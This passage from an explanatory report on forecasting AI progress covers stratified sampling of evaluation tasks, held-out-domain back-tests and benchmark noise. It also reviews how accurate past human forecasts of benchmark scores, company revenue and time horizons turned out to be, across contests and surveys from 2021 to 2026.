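The estimates are uncertain because developers chose whether to adopt the tools, and even careful matching can't rule out that some adopted them just before a busy project. Commits are also a crude measure of work, because an agent may save its changes more often without doing more work. If bottlenecks ease, for instance because AI takes over more of the reviewing, releases could rise quickly without any change in the coding trend. Forecasters can avoid the conversion by predicting an outcome directly,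 as participants in a 2025 survey did for AI companies' revenue.

### Sampling tasks from a defined population

A forecast about "software work" or "office work" needs a test that represents that work. Evaluators should first define the population, for example all the tasks that a company's engineers finished last year, weighted by the hours they took. They can then divide it into types of task, draw tasks at random from each type, and weight the results by each type's share of the hours:

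overall success rate = sum of (share × success rate for that type)

Suppose a job consists of three types of task, and a model has the success rates in this invented example.

| Type of task | Share of hours | Success rate | Cost per test task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that a program can check | 30% | 90% | $4 |
| Documents that an expert must grade | 50% | 60% | $100 |
| Work with other people | 20% | 20% | $100 |

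The overall success rate is 27 + 30 + 4, or 61%. With $10,000, an evaluator could run 2,500 of the cheap coding tasks and get 90% with a standard error of 0.6 points, but that estimates the success rate on coding tasks alone. The same money could instead pay for about 131 coding tasks, 71 documents and 23 tasks with other people, which would estimate the overall rate with a standard error of 3.4 points.

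Those sample sizes follow from a standard rule that the number of tasks of each type should be proportional to its share times the standard deviation of its results, divided by the square root of the cost per task. If one type costs 25 times as much per task as the others, it should still be tested, but with a fifth as many tasks as it would have if all tasks cost the same. Evaluators also need to redraw the sample when the work changes, and keep some old tasks so they can compare results across the two versions.

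To find out whether a forecasting method works beyond the domains it came from, a forecaster can hold out whole domains. The steps resemble a back-test:

1. Choose a domain, such as self-driving, and remove all its results.
2. Fit the method to the other domains, using only data from before a cut-off date.
3. Add the held-out domain's scores from before the cut-off, if the method needs a starting point, and forecast its later scores.
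4. Repeat for every domain and report each error separately.

The errors show how much growth differs between domains, which even a large test in one domain can't show. Related benchmarks have to be held out together. If a forecaster holds out one programming benchmark but keeps three others, the test will be much too easy, as with the withheld MMLU subjects. Five or six domains give only a rough estimate of the spread, but an interval that includes it is more realistic than one based on the assumption that every domain grows like software.

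### More tasks or better ones?

Adding tasks doesn't always make a test more useful. Heineman and colleagues compared the spread in scores between models with the fluctuation in a single model's scores late in training. The spread was larger relative to the fluctuation on a set of 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects than on the full test. They also tested how often small models' scores ranked two training datasets in the same order as larger models' scores did. The rankings agreed 2.6 percentage points more often with the 16 subjects than with the full test.

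They suspected that the noisy subjects contained more faulty questions. Of the 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of questions, 10 were among the 20 noisiest. This is weaker support than it sounds, because we would expect about seven by chance.

Choosing the least noisy subjects helps a developer compare two training methods with little compute, but it is risky for forecasting capability because it selects tasks for ease of measurement rather than importance. It may drop the kind of messy task that benchmarks already lack. An evaluator who finds a noisy domain should first check its answer keys and add questions or repeated runs. If the domain is still too noisy to forecast, the evaluator can leave it out of the trend and publish its score with a wide interval, so that readers know what the trend doesn't cover.

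## How accurate have people's forecasts of AI progress been?

Many forecasts of AI progress come from people's judgement instead of a fitted curve. If the forecasters state probabilities in advance, researchers can test these forecasts too by comparing them with the results.

### The 2021 contest on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group commissioned forecasts of the record scores on four benchmarks in June of each of the next four years. The forecasters were 60 to 70 people on Hypermind, a platform that pays for accurate probabilities. Two of the benchmarks were MMLU and MATH, which consists of problems from high-school mathematics contests. The other two tested vision, one with videos and one with images altered to mislead the model.

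| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | no |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | no |
| Videos | 73.0% | 75.3% | yes |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | yes |

The forecasters' worst miss was on the MATH benchmark, where the record in 2021 was 6.9%. According to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, they thought a score above 20% was extremely unlikely. They predicted a gain of 0.67 in log-odds, and the actual gain was 2.61.

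Part of the problem was Hypermind's software, which limited how wide some distributions could be. Eli Lifland, who also entered forecasts, thought that without this limit there was a 40% chance his MMLU interval would have contained the result. For MATH, he was 90% sure the result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid a forecasting group, Samotsvety, to predict the 2026 MATH record using software without the limit. The group gave only about a one in four chance that the record would be above 50.3% by then, but it reached that level in 2022.

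The 50.3% result came out on the very day the question closed. One day earlier, the record would still have been about 7% and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Later results leave less room for luck. The contest's median forecast for June 2025 was 52%, whereas Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) gives a record of 94.8% at the start of that year. (Metaculus is a public forecasting website. Its users' final median on this question was 95%, but they could change their answers until the day it closed, so this says little about their foresight.)

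### Judgement against a straight line

After the first results, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, along with his reasoning. He also worked out what the scores would be if progress continued at its past rate, so his judgement can be compared with extrapolation.

| | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Record in mid-2022 | 50.3% | 67.5% |
| Past rate continues | 85% | 89% |
| Steinhardt's median | 73% | 82% |
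| Hypermind's median in July 2022 | 64% | 72.5% |
| Result in June 2023 | 69.6% | 86.4% |

Extrapolation was most accurate on MMLU and least accurate on MATH, where the past rate came from two scores with a large jump between them. Fitting a line to the log-odds would have done no better, as it gives 88%. Steinhardt expected progress on MATH to slow because many other benchmarks had improved quickly at first and then more slowly. He was right, but a forecaster could have made the same assumption by extrapolating with a curve that flattens.

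His intervals also did well. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he reports that the results fell at the 41st percentile of his MATH distribution and the 66th percentile of his MMLU distribution. The Metaculus users did slightly better, while Hypermind's final MMLU forecast missed badly again. But both results were records set by OpenAI's GPT-4, unmodified on MMLU and with extra training on MATH. A forecaster who correctly guessed how good the next leading model would be was likely to do well on both questions, so this was closer to one successful test than two.

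Because Steinhardt had written down his reasons, he could also check whether he had been right for the right reasons. He had listed likely sources of improvement on MATH, with a rough number of points for each. Most did contribute, but he had overlooked that larger models usually train on more data, and that a new model might get less specialised mathematics training than the one before it. These errors partly cancelled out, and he couldn't have found either from his median alone.

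Experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record on general forecasting questions) made similar predictions in a 2022 tournament. Steinhardt judged that the experts did better on MATH and MMLU, but that their distributions were probably too narrow at the top. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds the two groups about equally accurate overall across 38 of the tournament's questions, including some on pandemics and climate change.

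### 421 forecasts for the end of 2025

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest ran a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress to the end of the year. Epoch AI analysed the results. Participants could add 80% intervals to their answers, and the last column of the table shows how many of those intervals contained the outcome.

| Question | Known at the time | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that contained it |
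|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60, later 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% of 146 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% of 130 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% of 127 |
| FrontierMath | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% of 132 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% of 111 |
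| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% of 111 |

Participants were not typical of AI experts, let alone the public. Most had found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Of the 73% with professional or academic experience in AI, four in five had five years or less. Half of all participants expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They scored slightly worse on the benchmark questions than those who expected such machines later, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

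The median FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, but it combines earlier answers that were too low with later ones that were too high. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the record from 2% to about 24%. The median answer before the announcement was around 30% below the final score, and the median answer after it was about 10% above. The new 24% baseline also came from OpenAI's own test, whereas the final score came from Epoch AI's, where o3's best score was about 19%.

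On Cybench, some participants expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores because strong cybersecurity results might attract scrutiny. Others argued that the tasks were hard but didn't extrapolate the existing trend. On SWE-bench Verified, several expected the score to rise quickly because developers were training models specifically for that kind of test. Epoch AI considers those arguments mostly right and isn't sure why the score stayed near 81%.

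Neither the survey medians nor the curves of Pimpale and colleagues were clearly more accurate on the three benchmarks where we can compare them. On SWE-bench Verified, the survey median missed by 7 points and the curve by 6. On Cybench, the survey median missed by 20 points and the curve by 16. On RE-Bench, the survey median missed by 0.03 and the curve by 0.40, though the curve was based on lightly tuned agents.

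### Why revenue was harder than benchmarks

The median revenue forecast of $16 billion was only about half the actual figure, partly because the baseline was out of date. Participants saw a baseline of $4.7 billion, which included OpenAI's revenue rate from August 2024, but the three companies' total was about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The forecast implies 3.4-fold growth from the $4.7 billion baseline. The same growth from $6.4 billion would give $21.8 billion, so the outdated baseline accounts for almost half the error on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold.

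Epoch AI also checked whether participants had confused a yearly rate with the total for the year. Of the 33 people who explained their answers, nine clearly used the yearly rate, two clearly used the total, and 22 gave explanations too vague to classify. So this confusion probably explains little of the gap.

Participants also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for its models in several areas. Their median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons. All three ratings rose. Yes-or-no forecasts are usually scored by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower scores are better. The three forecasts average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by answering 50% each time. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no outcome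 because OpenAI dropped the category.

Epoch AI suggests that participants did worse on real-world outcomes partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. Outcomes like these also depend on customers, voters and companies' own decisions, as with the persuasion question. The contrast with benchmarks is not so clear, though, because at least one benchmark forecast was also far too cautious. The median forecast for Cybench implied only about half of the actual gain, measured in log-odds.

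### Too low or too narrow

A forecaster can be biased, meaning too high or too low on average, or overconfident, meaning that the stated ranges are too narrow. Coverage, the share of outcomes that fall within the stated ranges, can't distinguish the two by itself.

| Actual errors | Outcomes inside the intervals | Misses above the intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Average 0, standard deviation 2 | 48% | 50% |
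| Average 1.3, standard deviation 1 | 49% | 99% |

Both forecasters' 80% intervals contain the outcome about half the time. The first forecaster needs wider intervals, while the second needs to raise every forecast by 1.3 and keep the intervals the same width.

An analyst can distinguish bias from overconfidence by noting where each outcome falls in its forecast distribution. For a calibrated forecaster, the outcomes are spread evenly over all the percentiles. Bias pushes them towards one end, and overconfidence pushes them towards both. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, applied this method to 69 questions. The percentiles showed no significant bias overall, because the forecasters' underestimates of progress on benchmarks cancelled out their overestimates of growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

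Prieto also found that when a forecast was too optimistic about progress, the outcome fell below the 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and 50th. With calibrated forecasts, it would fall between the 10th and 50th four times as often as below the 10th. So the overoptimistic forecasts were too high, and their lower tails were also too narrow. Only about 70% of the 69 forecasts did better than spreading the probability evenly over the question's whole range.

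Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, found a way to detect overconfidence before any outcome is known. In November 2024, he asked readers of *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024) to commit to predictions, many of them about 2027 and 2030, and to give 90% intervals for numerical questions. When readers predicted how many of the human participants in a programming contest the best AI system would beat, their intervals were so narrow and so scattered that at most half could turn out right, whatever the result (Carlini, 2025, *AI forecasting retrospective*).

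Suppose, for example, that four people give the 90% intervals 40–60, 55–75, 70–90 and 85–99. No value lies in more than two of these intervals, so at least two of the four people must be wrong. On a single question this could be bad luck, but Carlini reports overconfidence on all his questions. Comparing intervals this way can't show that a group is well calibrated, because overlapping intervals may all miss the correct answer. It also can't identify which individuals are overconfident.

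The benchmark intervals in the AI Digest survey look much better, and 81% of them contained the outcome, almost exactly the intended share. But the forecasts were for one year ahead, and fewer than half of the people who answered each question gave an interval. Those who did may have been the more careful forecasters. The 684 intervals also covered only five benchmark scores, so the result would have been quite different if one or two scores had come out higher.

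### Many answers, few tests

Adding forecasters makes the median of their answers more precise, but it doesn't add outcomes to check that median against. All 149 intervals for RE-Bench were forecasts of the same number, the best score at the end of 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro set that score, and if it had done much worse, many of the intervals would have missed the result at once.

As with back-tests, extra questions about the same few models add little independent evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives well-calibrated 80% intervals for five benchmarks. If the results were independent, all five would fall inside their intervals 33% of the time. If one surprise determined all five, they would all fall inside 80% of the time and all miss the other 20%. Five hits are therefore weak evidence of skill, and five misses are weaker evidence of incompetence than they seem. The 2022 misses on MATH and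 MMLU may have had one main cause, the rapid improvement of large language models, since the same forecasters did well on the two vision benchmarks.

Forecasts about different kinds of progress are a better test. In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research organisation, asked machine-learning researchers when AI would reach a range of milestones. Planned Obsolescence describes their answers as reasonably well calibrated overall, with language skills arriving sooner than expected and skills in games and robotics later. When Grace repeated the survey in mid-2022, researchers expected some writing milestones to take years, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 reached them within months.

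### A panel overtaken within weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. In late 2025, the panel predicted scores on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected the highest score to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

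A reader pointed out that this set has only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The 95% Wilson interval for that score is 15% to 58%, so the model's accuracy on similar problems could be barely above the 14% forecast for 2026. The forecast was still wrong, because the question was about the highest published score. On such a small test, forecasters need to allow for the chance that one of many attempts scores well by luck, as well as for better models.

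The panel also forecast the longest 80% time horizon on METR's tasks at the end of 2026. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. This exceeded the public's forecast and was close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

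The experts' forecast of an increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months implies doubling about every seven months, which is METR's long-run rate. With the four-month doubling time estimated for recent years, the forecast would have been 6.4 hours. The experts' forecast and the long-run trend both seem to have been too low for the same reason.

The experts' median answers were also hard to reconcile with each other. Their median date for an 80% time horizon of eight hours was 2030. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours takes 1.2 doublings, so over three or four years each doubling would take between 29 and 39 months. That would require a sharp slowdown right after 2026. Medians of separate questions don't have to match exactly, since different people may be in the middle each time, but such a large gap suggests that many experts answered the two questions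 without comparing them. Survey organisers can check each person's answers for such gaps and ask about them while the survey is still open.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that roughly half of the total variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from the uncertainty each expert reported. If the two variances are equal, the standard deviation of the combined forecast is √2, or about 1.4, times that of a typical expert. A range taken from only one expert will therefore usually be too narrow.

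### What the wording changed

Part of the LEAP survey asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would choose each of three scenarios as the best description of AI progress by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported these predicted shares as if they were the probabilities of the scenarios. titotal explained the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

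The share of a panel expected to vote for a scenario can differ greatly from the probability that the scenario wins the vote. Suppose one panelist is certain that progress will fall between two scenarios and that a quarter of the panel will vote for the faster one. Another thinks there is a 25% chance of very fast progress, which would lead everybody to vote for the faster scenario, and that otherwise nobody would. Both predict an average share of 25%, but only the second thinks the faster scenario has a 25% chance of winning. The Forecasting Research Institute later corrected its report and, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, also corrected that introduction to the panel. Another critic objected that even the slowest scenario described very capable AI systems, so panelists who expected less progress had no suitable option.

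The panel's forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is also easy to misread as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. The forecast is for the year in which most panelists will agree that AGI exists. The experts' median was 2050, on the condition that this happens before 2100. The median expert gave that condition an 80% chance, so combining the two answers gives a 40% chance by 2050. The experts' 75% date, under the same condition, was 2065, so the overall chance would reach 50% in about 2057 or 2058.

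### Forecasters who grade themselves

Few of the predictions in *AI 2027* can be scored against a single agreed number, so the forecasters themselves have done much of the assessment. Their *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (August 2026) reported that their timelines had become slightly shorter and that better modelling and evidence had made them somewhat more confident. The forecasters chose which evidence to count and how to weight it, so the update is not an independent assessment.

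Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch, a forecasting company, looked back at *AI 2027* about six months after it came out. FutureSearch had predicted a later date than *AI 2027*, and several forecasters had since moved their own dates later, which Schwarz took as slight evidence in FutureSearch's favour. He acknowledged that *AI 2027* would still have been closer to the truth if the predicted change came in 2029 or 2032. FutureSearch was also judging its own forecast, and it was relying on changes in other people's opinions rather than on outcomes. In 2026 the *AI 2027* team moved its dates earlier.

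Loosely worded predictions can be hard to grade, even for a careful forecaster. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that AI systems would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. She writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that she decided in the summer that the prediction had failed, but when she checked, she found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed. Her numerical forecast for the 50% time horizon was much easier to grade, and by early March it was clearly too low.

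Most recent reviews find that people underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. The trend extrapolations he published in 2025 were also too low. He found that company leaders were a little too optimistic, as events they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

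Some forecasts have also been clearly too optimistic. *2025 in AI predictions* lists a 60% confidence forecast that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize math problem in 2025, and an offer to bet up to $100,000 that a company would have AGI by the end of that year. Neither prediction came true. Such collections probably contain too many bold claims, because people remember those best, so they can't show how often optimists are wrong. To measure that, someone would have to record a group's forecasts before the results are known and grade all of them, including the dull ones.
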